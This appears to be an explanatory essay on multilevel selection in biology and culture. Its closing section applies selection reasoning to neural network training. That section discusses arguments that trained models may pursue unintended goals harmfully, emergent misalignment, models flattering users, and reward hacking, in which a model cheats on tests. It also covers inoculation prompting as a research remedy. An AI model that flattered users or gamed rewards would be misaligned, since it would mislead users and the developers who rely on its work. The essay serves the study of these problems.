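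Snowflake yeast shows why the fall in solitary fitness doesn't drive the change. William Ratcliff and colleagues selected brewer's yeast for fast settling and obtained snowflake-shaped clusters, which can arise when a cell loses the gene regulator ACE2. Round cells do best alone, but elongated cells can pack into a cluster in greater numbers, so selection on clusters favours them. Bourrat and colleagues consider a case in which elongated cells also do better alone. The clusters would evolve in the same way, but solitary fitness would rise.

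An experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* had seemed to show decoupling directly. In work published in 2014, Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues propagated bacterial mats over many generations through a life cycle with a body-like phase and a germ-like phase. They then compared 14 evolved lineages with 15 ancestral ones. In competition with an ancestral strain over one mat generation, the evolved mats persisted more often but contained fewer cells.

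The persistence measurement spans a full generation of mats, while the cell counts come from the growth of a single mat, because counting cells over entire life cycles was not practical. Hammerschmidt also co-wrote the 2022 paper, which reinterprets the result as a trade-off between two traits, in which most mutations that made mats persist also reduced the number of cells in them.

Two of the 14 lineages escaped this trade-off, and their mats persisted better without losing cells. They had evolved a genetic switch that depended on the gene *mutS* and moved them quickly and predictably between the two phases. Bourrat and colleagues propose that such "trade-off breaking" marks a transition. In their model, most mutations that improve survival reduce growth, and vice versa, so a population first finds the best compromise. It then improves further, but more slowly, through rare mutations that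 benefit both. Two lineages are weak evidence for this sequence, and the suggestion that a higher mutation rate let them get ahead of the others is tentative.

Cyanobacteria are a clearer case. They release oxygen when they photosynthesise, and some also capture nitrogen from the air with an enzyme that oxygen disables. Certain single-celled species therefore photosynthesise during the day and capture nitrogen at night. *Anabaena* grows in filaments and does both at once. Its specialised cells capture nitrogen and exchange it for carbon products from neighbouring cells, an arrangement that could not benefit a lone cell.

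### Cancer as the reverse case

Michod classifies mutations by their effects on the cell and on the organism. Cancer mutations, like those that produce defectors in his model, help the cell and harm the organism. Selection among cells can also help the organism by removing mutations that harm both.

A germ line keeps defectors out of the next generation but doesn't stop them from spreading in the rest of the body. In the calculation above, 41 per cent of those other cells would still be defectors. Long-lived bodies therefore need other controls on cell division, and cancer arises when these fail. Cancer only partly reverses the transition to multicellular life, since tumour cells multiply as independent cells would but usually die with the body.

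A tumour grows because selection among cells favours those that divide fastest. The controls that the tumour escapes hold these cells back, so selection among cells cannot explain them. These controls spread because organisms that had them left more offspring.

### The origin of life as a change of level

In *The first major transition*, Koonin (2026) extends this reasoning to a time before cells. He argues that life began with protocells, compartments that contained chemical reactions and could grow and split without genes. Copying RNA takes energy and a steady supply of building blocks, and he thinks only such compartments could have provided both. At first, selection among the short RNA molecules copied inside protocells would have favoured only faster copying. Most of these molecules would have been parasites that used up the protocell's resources, but some might have helped it by speeding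 up a useful reaction.

Koonin describes a simulation in which protocells with both helpful and parasitic RNA compete against empty ones. When RNA copies itself as fast as it can, the parasites multiply, the protocells that contain them run out of resources, and the empty ones win. When it copies itself once per protocell division, the protocells with RNA win and eventually contain only the helpful kind.

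This outcome depends on protocells dividing their molecules unevenly. Suppose a protocell containing four helpful and four parasitic molecules splits. If it divided them evenly, each daughter would inherit two parasites. If each molecule is instead equally likely to end up in either daughter, independently of the others, a given daughter has a 1 in 16 chance of receiving no parasites and a 15 in 16 chance of receiving at least one helpful molecule. Selection among protocells can then favour the few without parasites.

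Some of the steps are chemically plausible. Researchers have seen fatty bubbles grow and divide through simple physical processes, and have recently evolved an RNA molecule of only 45 units that copies RNA. Neither finding shows that protocells came before genes, and Koonin knows of no living cell that reproduces without genes. The simulation also assumes that helpful RNA makes a protocell more likely to reproduce successfully. But if Koonin is right, a weak form of selection among whole compartments, favouring those that lasted longest, is older than selection among genes.

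### When selection among the parts stops being enough

Okasha distinguishes two ways of explaining a transition. Genic explanations show what each unit gained by joining, and hierarchical ones show why selection between the new wholes came to outweigh selection within them. The genic approach explains much about fraternal transitions, in which related units join. A somatic cell that never founds a colony helps germ cells with the same genes to do so, as a sterile worker ant helps her queen reproduce. Kin selection can't explain why unrelated cells united. Okasha suggests that biologists have to explain these unions by what the cells could do as a group. Even then, each partner must have gained something at the start.

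So gene-level explanations can still apply after a transition, but explanations by selection among cells no longer do. The somatic cells of *Pleodorina* leave no descendants outside their colony, so their design spread because colonies with such cells left more colonies, not because the cells out-reproduced other cells.

Some proposed markers of this point are better evidence than others. Loss of independent reproduction is easy to recognise but not sufficient, since a virus also cannot reproduce outside a cell, yet it often harms the cell. High heritability of group fitness is not sufficient either. In the simplified scaffolding example, the founder of a patch completely determines how many cells the patch sends out, yet the patch is only a place where cells eat. A broken trade-off is better evidence, provided that the mutation that broke it would not have helped a solitary cell, because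 single cells can also escape trade-offs through ordinary innovations.

This last test can give different results for different traits of the same organism. In *Pleodorina*, the smaller cells, which only swim, have to be explained in terms of colonies, while the larger cells still swim and divide much as their solitary ancestors did.

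## Species and human cultures as higher levels

Biologists can treat a colony of *Pleodorina* much like any other organism. Species and human societies are less like organisms. A society, for example, may flourish for centuries without producing a daughter society. Researchers have nevertheless used selection among species to explain trends in the fossil record, and selection among societies to explain the spread of human customs.

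### Births and deaths of species

Selection among species is a case of MLS2, so a species' fitness depends on how often it splits into new species and how long it lasts. Nobody can measure this unless species have a beginning and an end. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1972 that they do, because under their theory of punctuated equilibrium a species forms quickly by geological standards and then changes little until it goes extinct. A long-term trend could then come from differences in how species multiply. For example, if large mammal species split more often than small ones, the average species would become larger even if no species changed in size.

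Three years later Steven Stanley used the term "species selection" for any pattern in which some groups of species multiply more than others. Lieberman and Vrba (2005) point out in *Stephen Jay Gould on species selection* that Stanley thought these groups succeeded because their organisms were better adapted. But if the organisms explain the success, it is unclear what selection among species adds to the explanation.

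Vrba had raised the problem in 1980 with a case from Africa. The alcelaphines, which include wildebeest and hartebeests, have split into many species. Impala, which anatomy suggests are their closest relatives, have split into very few. Lieberman and Vrba (1995), in *Hierarchy Theory, Selection, and Sorting*, attribute the difference to how the animals use resources. Alcelaphines are ecological specialists and impala are generalists. When the climate changes, a specialist's habitat can break up into patches, and the isolated populations may die out or become new species. Generalists can live in the country between the patches, so their populations stay connected. The number of species is then a side effect of how individual antelopes live. Vrba called this the effect hypothesis. It describes a cross-level by-product in which species are the upper level.

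The alcelaphines have far more species, so they have been much more successful by the MLS2 measure. However, Vrba estimated that the two groups contain about the same number of individual animals, which means the alcelaphines have not been more successful by a count of organisms.

### Sorting and selection

Vrba and Gould (1986), in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, proposed distinguishing sorting from selection. Sorting is any difference in birth and death rates among the members of a population, and selection is one possible cause of it. Species may multiply at different rates because selection acts on them as species, because selection acts on their organisms, or by chance. Processes at higher or lower levels can likewise cause sorting among genes and organisms.

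The distinction corrects an easy mistake, but it does not settle what counts as species selection. Vrba's emergent character criterion requires a trait of the species as a whole, such as how its populations are distributed, while Lloyd and Gould's emergent fitness criterion does not. Lieberman and Vrba object that in sexual species any heritable difference in species' success meets Lloyd and Gould's criterion, because species do not exchange genes and so multiply or die out separately. The antelopes would then count as species selection after all.

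The two sides agree about some cases for different reasons. Suppose the animals in one group of species are all alike in their tolerance of heat, while those in a related group vary. When the climate warms, more of the uniform species die out. Vrba and Lieberman lean towards calling this species selection because variability belongs to a whole gene pool and not to any one animal. Lloyd and Gould call it species selection because variability affects the species' fitness. Gould moved from a broad definition to a narrow one and back, and wrote that no other subject in evolutionary theory had "so engaged and confused" him.

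### Snails that changed in one direction

A species-level trait and a matching trend are not enough to show species selection. In the marine snail family Turritellidae, some species have larvae that drift in the plankton and others do not. Without drifting larvae, populations are isolated from one another, which should make new species form more often. Species with non-drifting larvae outnumber the others by two or three to one, and several palaeontologists took this as evidence of species selection.

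In 1993 Lieberman and colleagues used mitochondrial DNA to reconstruct the snails' family tree. Species with non-drifting larvae had arisen from species with drifting larvae at least twice, and the reverse change seemed rare or absent. A snail lineage that has lost the structures its larvae need for feeding in the plankton may be unable to regain them.

One-way change could produce the trend by itself. Suppose all species start with drifting larvae, 2 per cent of these lineages switch to non-drifting larvae every million years, and both kinds of species multiply equally fast. After 66 million years, about 73 per cent of species would have non-drifting larvae, a ratio of nearly three to one. In the Price equation with species as the units, the covariance term would be zero, and the transmission term, which measures differences between parent and daughter species, would account for the whole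 change. Lieberman and Vrba conclude that species selection played at most a minor part.

### Nightshades that lose a trait and keep it

Many species in the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and potatoes, are self-incompatible, meaning that a plant rejects its own pollen. The female part of the flower produces toxins that pollen can neutralise only if it comes from a plant with different variants of the recognition gene. A plant in which this system fails can fertilise itself, which is useful when mates or pollinators are scarce. Lineages have lost the system many times, and there is strong evidence that none has regained it, yet many species still have it.

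Without some opposing process, self-incompatibility should be disappearing. In *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility*, Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues (2010) found that self-incompatible lineages have a higher net diversification rate than self-compatible ones. This is the rate at which species form minus the rate at which they go extinct.

A short calculation shows how large this advantage has to be. Let x be the share of species that are self-incompatible, a their advantage in net diversification and q the rate at which they lose the trait. The share then changes at a rate of:

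x(1 − x)a − qx

The first term is the covariance between the trait and species' fitness, and the second is the effect of transmission. They balance when x = 1 − q/a. With invented rates of 0.20 per million years for a and 0.12 for q, the share settles at 40 per cent, where the advantage adds 4.8 percentage points every million years and losses remove the same amount. If q were larger than a, the trait would eventually disappear. The worm's mitochondrial deletion persists through a similar balance, but in that case selection at the higher level acts against the variant instead of favouring it.

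This case is better evidence for species selection than the antelopes or the snails. One-way change cannot explain why self-incompatibility persists, because the change is towards losing it. Selection among plants cannot explain it either, as long as that selection favours self-fertilisation. A biologist who knew only which plants left more offspring within each species would predict the wrong trend for the family.

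The main doubt is whether self-incompatibility itself makes species multiply faster, because methods of this kind can attribute the effect of one trait to another. Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*, therefore retested the result with 651 of the family's roughly 3,000 species. An obvious alternative explanation was the number of chromosome sets. Most pollen has one set, but a grain with two can carry two variants of the recognition gene, which together neutralise the toxins of any flower. Doubling the chromosomes therefore destroys self-incompatibility, and all the species with extra sets can fertilise themselves. But among self-compatible species, those with and without extra sets multiplied at similar rates, while self-incompatible species multiplied faster than both.

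The team also allowed for a hidden factor, some unmeasured trait or circumstance that affects how fast species multiply. They compared models on a logarithmic scale on which a difference above 10 counts as strong evidence:

- The hidden factor alone explained the data better than self-incompatibility alone, by 41.
- Self-incompatibility and the hidden factor together did better than the hidden factor alone, by 20.

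So the association still holds, but it is only part of the explanation. Self-incompatible species had a large advantage in plants with one state of the hidden factor and a smaller advantage in plants with the other.

Whether to call this species selection also depends on the mechanism. Self-incompatibility is a trait of individual plants, so the case might be another side effect under Vrba's definition. But a plant that cannot fertilise itself has to mix its genes with another's, which affects the amount and distribution of genetic variation within a species. If species multiply faster because of that variation, and daughter species inherit it, the case meets Vrba's definition too. The measured rates do not show which mechanism is responsible.

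### Cultural group selection

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson have proposed that selection among human groups acts on culture. Groups differ in their customs and institutions, and some of these help a group to farm, trade or fight. Such customs spread when the groups that have them grow, replace other groups, attract migrants or are copied by their neighbours. Over many generations, living under these customs could also favour genes that make people better at following them.

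Selection between cultural groups has to meet Lewontin's conditions at the level of the group. Groups must differ in their customs, the differences must affect how well the groups do, and later groups must resemble the ones they came from. Groups can meet these conditions without genetic inheritance, because children can learn customs from their elders and newcomers can adopt them to fit in or to avoid punishment.

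The first condition is much easier to meet for culture than for genes. People who marry into a neighbouring group bring their genes with them, but their children usually grow up with local customs. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries, using a survey of values to measure culture. Differences between countries accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in survey answers and about 0.5 per cent of the genetic variation.

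In Hamilton's rule, relatedness is here again the share of variation that lies between groups. If that share is 0.5 per cent, altruism spreads only if its benefit is more than 200 times its cost. If it is 8 per cent, the benefit only needs to exceed 12.5 times the cost. The same arithmetic applies to a custom if one measures cost and benefit by how many people later follow it. However, the survey does not measure the other two conditions, and people's answers to questions about their values may have little to do with whether their country prospers.

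### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, thinks that the theory retells history in Darwinian words. He accepts that groups could undergo natural selection if they split into daughter groups that inherited their traits, varied by blind copying errors and competed to leave the most descendants. Human groups, he argues, fall short in three respects:

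- Success usually means size, wealth or power and not the number of copies. Monotheistic religions are successful because they have many followers, although nobody claims that they have split into more religions than polytheistic ones.
- The variation is not blind, because leaders and reformers design institutions to meet a need.
- The group that succeeds is the original one. Rome conquered its neighbours itself. It did not produce a line of small Roman empires that differed slightly and gradually outnumbered other empires.

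Without these features, Pinker thinks, talk of selection adds nothing to ordinary cause and effect. A river wears away soft rock and leaves hard rock behind, but calling this selection explains nothing further. Selection is a useful explanation only when many rounds of copying produce a result that one could not have predicted from a single round.

In *Too late*, Henrich replied that models of cultural evolution and group selection had already proved useful. A model can be useful without closely copying genetic evolution. Few historians, for example, would have thought to compare variation within and between countries. But usefulness does not answer Pinker's objection that most of the cases lack parents and offspring.

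His point about designed variation is weaker. Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from, and Muir's hens underwent selection that a breeder had planned. Design makes selection unnecessary only when the designers know what will work. Suppose the founders of 100 towns each devise a system for fighting fires, and 20 of the systems work. If most of the other 80 towns burn down, planning explains why every town had a system, but only the fires explain why nearly all the surviving towns have good ones. If the survivors then found new towns and pass on their systems with small changes, selection can repeat. Pinker does not insist on genes, since he accepts genetic algorithms (computer programs that copy and alter candidate solutions to a problem) as real cases of selection.

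### Three ways for a custom to spread

The complaint about missing offspring is harder to answer, and it applies to some cases more than others. Imagine ten villages of 100 people each, four of which fine anyone who takes irrigation water out of turn. Some time later, 80 per cent of the people live under this rule. That could have happened in at least three ways:

| What happened | Villages with the rule | People under the rule |
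|---|---|---|
| The four villages each split in two, and four of the others died out | 4 of 10, then 8 of 10 | 40%, then 80% |
| The four villages doubled in size through births, and the others shrank from 600 people to 200 | 4 of 10 throughout | 40%, then 80% |
| Four of the other villages copied the rule | 4 of 10, then 8 of 10 | 40%, then 80% |

If a rule for sharing water spreads because villages with the rule split more often, this is MLS2, and even Pinker's conditions are close to being met. If those villages grow faster but do not produce new villages, this is MLS1. If villages copy the rule from one another and do not differ in births or survival, the Price equation with villages as the units puts the whole change in the transmission term. One could call this selection among rules, since the rule was copied more often than its rivals, but it is not selection among villages. Boyd and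 Richerson still count imitation of successful groups as a form of cultural group selection. This broad usage makes the theory apply to more of history, but it also means that evidence that a custom spread is not by itself evidence that groups reproduced.

Writers on firms face the same choice. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, compares a firm's routines to genes and applies the two-level Price equation to differences between and within groups in an organisation. He notes that institutional knowledge also passes sideways between organisations, which genes rarely do in animals. In his account, groups that perform better expand their influence. Pinker says selection does not act on this measure of success, and the Price equation holds whether or not anything has been copied.

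### Customs and inherited motives

Pinker also objects to the claim that group selection gave people an inborn readiness to sacrifice themselves for their group. He argues that if it had, people should make such sacrifices spontaneously and without reward, as a bee does when it stings an intruder. If selection instead favoured people who looked after themselves and their kin, sacrifice should mostly depend on pressure or payment.

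Pinker finds the second pattern in both history and experiments. Early states relied on slaves and conscripts, and modern armies have shot deserters. In the experiments, players can put money into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Contributions typically dwindle over repeated rounds but recover when players can fine those who give little. Some players pay to fine even strangers they will never meet again, which supporters of group selection have taken as a sign of altruism. Pinker answers that people's instincts developed where they could rarely count on being anonymous, so the players may be protecting their reputations out of habit.

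The small genetic differences between neighbouring countries support Pinker on this point, at least if past human groups were equally alike. But the evidence of coercion counts much less against selection on customs. Pinker cites a study by Sarah Mathew and Boyd of warfare among the Turkana, herders in East Africa, as evidence that men avoid dangerous fighting unless others shame or punish them. A custom of punishing cowards could itself help one group defeat another. Pinker grants that a group which coerced its members effectively might expand at its neighbours' expense. He denies only that this would reveal anything about the members' inherited psychology, or that calling it selection improves on the historian's account.

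### Reasoning by analogy from organisms

When a zebra has a foal, there is a new individual to count, it resembles its parents, and its parents' speed may be one reason it exists. These three features usually occur together in organisms, but larger units can have some without the others, so finding one does not establish the rest. Antelope species have daughter species that can be counted, but the differences in how many they have seem to be caused by individual antelopes. The snail species can also be counted, but the trend can be explained by daughter species that differ from their parents. Rome had traits that caused its success but no comparable line of daughter empires. A custom that spreads by imitation has many copies, but they are not the offspring of the group that had it first.

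Even where all three are present, selection among large units may have had too few rounds to build anything complicated. If species last three million years on average, 60 million years allows about 20 generations of species. That is enough to change how common a trait is, but not to assemble an organ from hundreds of small improvements. Lloyd notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that work on species selection has often blurred her distinction between being an interactor and having adaptations. In the nightshades, selection among species can explain why so many still reject their own pollen, but the fit between the toxins and the genes that neutralise them has to be explained by selection among plants and their genes.

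## Selection pressure in the training of neural networks

Computer scientists also explain traits by selection. For example, they may say that training "selects for" flattery because people give flattering answers high ratings. "Selection pressure" here means that a process systematically tends to keep or strengthen some variants over others. To judge such an explanation, we need to know what the variants are and whether their success explains the behaviour of the whole system.

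### How training works

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The usual way to train one is gradient descent. The training program runs the network on some examples and calculates a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. For each parameter, it calculates the slope, which is how fast the loss would change if the parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. If the slope is 3 and the step size is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.03. The program repeats this many times with new examples. Developers of language models first train them to predict text, then usually train them further by rewarding some responses over others.

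Selection could act on at least four things here:

| Candidate | Where variants come from | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the parameters | The program calculates one change per step | The program applies it |
| A circuit, or group of parameters that together do a job | Parts of one network may do similar jobs | Training strengthens some and weakens others |
| A whole model | Developers train several versions | Developers keep the best and may build on copies of it |
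| A line of products | Companies release different models | Successful lines get successors |

The ordinary training of a single model does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Each step overwrites the model's one set of parameters, so there is no population of variants that reproduce at different rates. Whole models and lines of products can meet the conditions, and the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection acts on populations of AI systems.

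### One equation for breeding and training

The mathematics of the two processes is nevertheless very similar. The geneticist Russell Lande's equation predicts how selection changes the averages of several traits at once:

change in average traits = G × β

- β lists the slopes, which are how much relative fitness rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same.
- G is a matrix, or table of numbers, that holds the heritable variance of each trait and the covariances between traits.

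Suppose that zebras' speed has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with leg length. If fitness rises by 0.1 for each unit of speed and does not depend directly on leg length, average speed rises by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Average leg length also rises, by 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, because it covaries with speed.

A gradient step also multiplies a matrix by a list of slopes. In the simplest method, the matrix has the step size along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so a parameter with a slope of zero does not move. Other methods use different matrices, such as the one in Newton's method, which adjusts each step to how sharply the loss curves.

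Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both equations from the Price equation:

1. Treat many alternative parameter settings as a population, and scale fitness so that its average is 1. The selection term of the Price equation is then Cov(w, θ), where w is fitness and θ is the parameter.
2. Fit a straight line to fitness plotted against the parameter. If its slope is f, the covariance equals f × Var(θ).
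3. With several parameters, the variance becomes a matrix M and the slope becomes a list of slopes. The result, Mf, is Lande's equation.
4. Let the population shrink around its average until only one setting is left. The fitted slopes become the gradient, and a matrix from some other source, such as one that the designer of the algorithm chooses, replaces the population's variances.

Frank's full law adds terms for noise and for other systematic changes, such as momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one. It covers most standard training methods, including Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent.

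The fourth step removes the population, and with it the variation that selection needs. If we apply the Price equation to a single model, the covariance is zero because there are no other models for it to differ from. The whole update is then in the transmission term, as it was for the villages that copied a water rule from their neighbours. Frank can keep the update in the first term because calculating it requires only a matrix and a list of slopes, wherever they come from. Both accounts give the same new parameters, so we can't tell from the arithmetic whether selection took place.

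Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The law also covers Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by a measure of how well it predicted the data. This measure corresponds to relative fitness. Hypotheses do not have offspring, so a process can fit the law without involving reproduction.

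Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, tries to get closer to biology. He objects that we can use Frank's law to label the parts of an algorithm but not to identify which evolutionary process, if any, would produce that algorithm. In particular, Frank adds the noise without deriving it from genetic drift, the random change that occurs because populations are finite.

Grimmer starts with a large asexual population and divides it into small lineages. The average of one lineage corresponds to a network's parameters, and the variance within it corresponds to the matrix that scales each step. For the lineages to add up to the right population, their averages must also vary at random by a definite amount. To a first approximation:

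noise variance = variance added by mutation − increase in variance within the lineage

The variation that mutation supplies has to appear within lineages or between them. Suppose mutation adds a variance of 0.04 in each generation. If the variance within the lineage stays at 1, the noise needs a variance of 0.04, but if the variance within the lineage rises to 1.03, the noise needs a variance of only 0.01.

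With this noise added, gradient descent and several versions of Newton's method become faithful simulations of evolution in Grimmer's sense. Adam also needs a change to its momentum term. The result gives biologists a new way to simulate selection, but training one network without the noise still involves no population.

Some training methods discard variants. Grimmer describes work by Whitelam and colleagues (2021), who showed that randomly changing a network's parameters and accepting or rejecting each change approximates gradient descent with added noise. So training can move a network along similar paths whether or not it rejects variants.

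The shared form also doesn't settle which level explains a trained network, since the same update can be added up over single parameters, circuits or layers. A parameter's slope depends on the other parameters. Suppose a network's output is a × b. Raising a by 1 adds 2 to the output if b is 2 and subtracts 2 if b is −2. Like the sickle-cell variant, a has no constant effect of its own. A list of parameter changes fully records what training did, but it would be greedy reductionism to explain an ability by single parameters without asking what they do together.

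### From what training rewards to what a model wants

The most disputed inference is from what training rewards to what the model wants. Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it tends to choose actions that bring the outcome about in many circumstances.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers will not get the goals they train for. Their main argument is a comparison with evolution:

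1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised our ancestors' reproductive success.
2. The minds it produced want other things, such as sex, which used to lead to children. People now use contraception without feeling that they have missed their purpose.
3. Gradient descent similarly favours whatever lowers the loss.
4. A trained model may therefore want things that merely went along with a low loss during training, and may pursue them in harmful ways once circumstances change.

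Humans are a good counterexample to inferring a product's goals from the criterion that selected it, since few people try to maximise their number of descendants. But the argument that a trained model is therefore likely to have the wrong goals relies on another inference between levels, because it assumes that training resembles evolution in the ways that matter.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, mainly disputes the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while attempts to control AI fail, as human abilities leapt ahead of biological evolution. He explains the human leap by a peculiarity of evolution. Before culture, almost everything a brain learned was lost when its owner died. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution makes one. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth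 of what each generation learns, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope argues that AI training has no similar loss of learning for developers to fix, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model.

The same two-level arrangement explains the mismatch in goals. Selection acted on genomes, genomes built brains with certain reward signals, and each brain learned its values from those signals and its experience. Gradient descent changes the network itself, so Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is the better comparison. He also rejects contraception as an example of a system that learned in one environment and then misbehaved in another, because the people who use it grew up in the modern world. In his terms, they and their distant ancestors are separate training runs.

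Pope is right that the human case does not directly show what a finished model will do in a new setting. But his better comparison, with learning within a lifetime, does not show that models acquire the intended goals. A child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may come to love music or praise, or may stop practising when she leaves home. Pope says that learning within a lifetime is not very informative about AI, only more informative than evolution. In a reply to a critic under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he said he rejected both the human leap as evidence for an AI leap and attempts to keep using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development.

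Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, offered a partial defence of the comparison in 2025. According to *A lens on the sharp left turn optimization slack*, he replaces evolution with an imagined intelligent designer, "Ev", who sets up humanity's initial conditions and is then absent for 100,000 years. This version concerns whether a system will keep to its designer's aims if it goes on learning with nobody to correct it, and does not require training to work like natural selection. It is relevant to AI systems that learn by themselves for long periods, but much less so to a model whose parameters stay fixed once training ends.

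A different reply questions the first step of the argument, because fitness measures selection and is not its target. Suppose a moth breeder lets all her light moths breed but only half of her dark ones. The light moths then have twice the fitness of the dark ones. If she reverses the rule, the dark moths have twice the fitness. She is selecting for colour in both cases, and fitness only measures how strongly she favours it. Natural selection likewise favoured particular traits in our ancestors, including an enjoyment of sex and a desire to care for children, rather than giving them a single goal of fitness. Most people still have these traits.

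If this is right, people have kept the dispositions that selection gave them, and a trained model might likewise keep those that training strengthened. That is reassuring only if the developers intended those dispositions. Praise from users can strengthen flattery as well as helpfulness, and a model that kept both would continue to flatter users.

Other critics of the argument prefer a comparison with selective breeding, because a breeder chooses both the environment and the selection criterion, much as developers choose the training text and what to reward. Dogs are a hopeful example, since people bred them for how they behave around people, and many breeds rarely attack anyone. Gradient descent should also be more precise than breeding, because it adjusts every parameter and does not depend on a useful mutation arising. A language model can also represent a complicated idea such as human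 welfare, which a dog's genome cannot, although a model that represents an idea may not act on it.

Breeding also shows that selecting for one trait can bring unwanted traits with it. When breeders selected the caged hens that individually laid the most eggs, they also got more hens that bullied others. Developers who reward a model for passing a test face the same problem if the model can pass by cheating.

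### Training the same behaviour with different results

Experiments on trained models are better evidence than any of these comparisons. Pope's rule of thumb is that training a model to do X in circumstance Y mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar circumstances. The rule is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which behaviours and circumstances will count as similar. For instance, researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

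A method called inoculation prompting changes what the model learns from the same bad behaviour. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the behaviour they do not want. They leave the instruction out when they put the model to use. The Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports three results from work by Tan and colleagues (2025):

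- Inoculation can prevent emergent misalignment.
- It can make a model learn only one of two traits.
- It can stop a trait from passing subliminally from one model to another, that is, through training data that seem to have nothing to do with the trait.

The blog also reports that Azarbal and colleagues (2025) used inoculation while training a model through rewards, and that inoculation can reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by cheating instead of doing the task.

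In these experiments, how the model behaves in other situations does not depend only on which behaviour training strengthens. This is probably because the instruction changes what the behaviour means. A model that cheats on a programming test is disobeying the user if asked for an honest solution, but obeying if asked to pass the test by any means. Training the model to cheat could strengthen disobedience in general in the first case, but need not in the second.

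The zebras' legs suggest how this could happen. Suppose that a model's scores for cheating and for general dishonesty depend on two parameters:

- Cheating rises by 1 for each unit of either parameter.
- Dishonesty rises by 1 for each unit of the second parameter and does not depend on the first.

In a toy model with two parameters, cheating is the sum of both and dishonesty equals the second. A training step of size 0.1 that rewards cheating raises each parameter by 0.1. Cheating therefore rises by 0.2, and dishonesty rises by 0.1 even though the step did not reward it. If an added instruction made cheating depend only on the first parameter, the same step would leave dishonesty unchanged. Real models have far more parameters, and this is only one possible mechanism by which rewarding one trait could change another.

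Anthropic's own study of the method found that how strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour only roughly predicts how well it inoculates against that behaviour, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. The results also measure models' behaviour, which is indirect evidence of their goals. They still count against assuming that rewarding good conduct guarantees good goals, or that rewarding a particular kind of cheating always produces a dishonest model.

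### Selection inside a network

If selection acted on circuits within a network, they might compete at the network's expense, as mitochondrial genomes do in the worm. Plain gradient descent leaves little room for this. For a small step, the change in the loss is approximately:

−step size × (slope₁² + slope₂² + ...)

In gradient descent, a small step in any parameter lowers the loss on the current batch by an amount proportional to the square of that parameter's slope, so no parameter's move raises the loss. All the parameters follow slopes of the same loss, whereas a worm's mitochondrial genomes can multiply whether or not the worm does well. A step can still make the network worse on examples outside the current batch, and the loss may reward the wrong thing, but neither is a conflict between parts of the network.

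Some writers on AI safety proposed in 2026 that circuits can form coalitions. They start from the fact that, in a population of 1,000, natural selection can hardly act on a fitness advantage of 0.01 per cent, because chance outweighs it. Training has a similar limit because each step uses a random sample of examples, which makes the gradients noisy. Parts of a network whose separate effects are too small for training to act on might have a large enough combined effect if they all worked through a shared core, as many chemical pathways in cells run through a few central reactions. The parts would then succeed or fail together, and might in time suppress rivals within the group.

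This is a hypothesis about how a known arrangement arose in cells, but a conjecture when applied to neural networks. Circuits can depend on one another, but when training strengthens a circuit, the circuit does not leave more copies than its rivals. Because training adjusts all the parameters to reduce a single loss, it is also unclear what a coalition of circuits would have to police.

A related proposal is selection for selectability. If an environment keeps switching between two states, a lineage that can adjust with one common mutation will recover faster than a lineage that needs three rare ones. The bacterial mats that evolved a genetic switch between two phases of their life cycle may be an example. Similarly, training can change a network so that later small steps are more useful. This effect is fairly well established, but attributing it to selection for selectability is speculative.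 A single run contains no rival networks that learn less easily, so the later benefit could be what Williams called fortuitous. The idea is more plausible for lines of models, because developers compare many designs and keep those that train well.

Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022), in *Design for an Individual*, make the comparison in the other direction, using machine learning to explain how new biological individuals arise. They ask when an explanation has to refer to a collective and not just to the particles that make it up. In their view, the collective affects the direction of selection when the same change in a particle helps in one context and harms in another. Non-additive effects alone are not enough. If more of a trait always helps its bearer, but helps more in some groups than in others, the group affects only how fast the trait spreads.

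Division of labour is their main example. Suppose that a pair of cells does well only if one reproduces and the other does the work of the body:

| | Partner reproduces | Partner does body work |
|---|---|---|
| Cell reproduces | 0 | 1 |
| Cell does body work | 1 | 0 |

If both kinds of partner are equally common, each role has an average value of 0.5, so neither has an advantage. The value depends on whether the two roles differ, which is a property of the pair. In machine learning, this is a standard example of a function that no weighted sum of the inputs can represent. A network needs units between input and output to represent it. One unit can detect whether at least one cell reproduces and another whether both do, and subtracting the second from the first gives the correct value.

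Watson and colleagues propose that evolutionary transitions are equivalent to deep learning, which is learning in neural networks with several layers. They suggest that the conditions for evolving a new level of individuality are the same as those for learning the kinds of function these networks learn. They present this as a hypothesis and discuss a difficulty it faces. If a collective must contain different kinds of cell but reproduces through a single cell, something in its development must recreate those differences in each generation.

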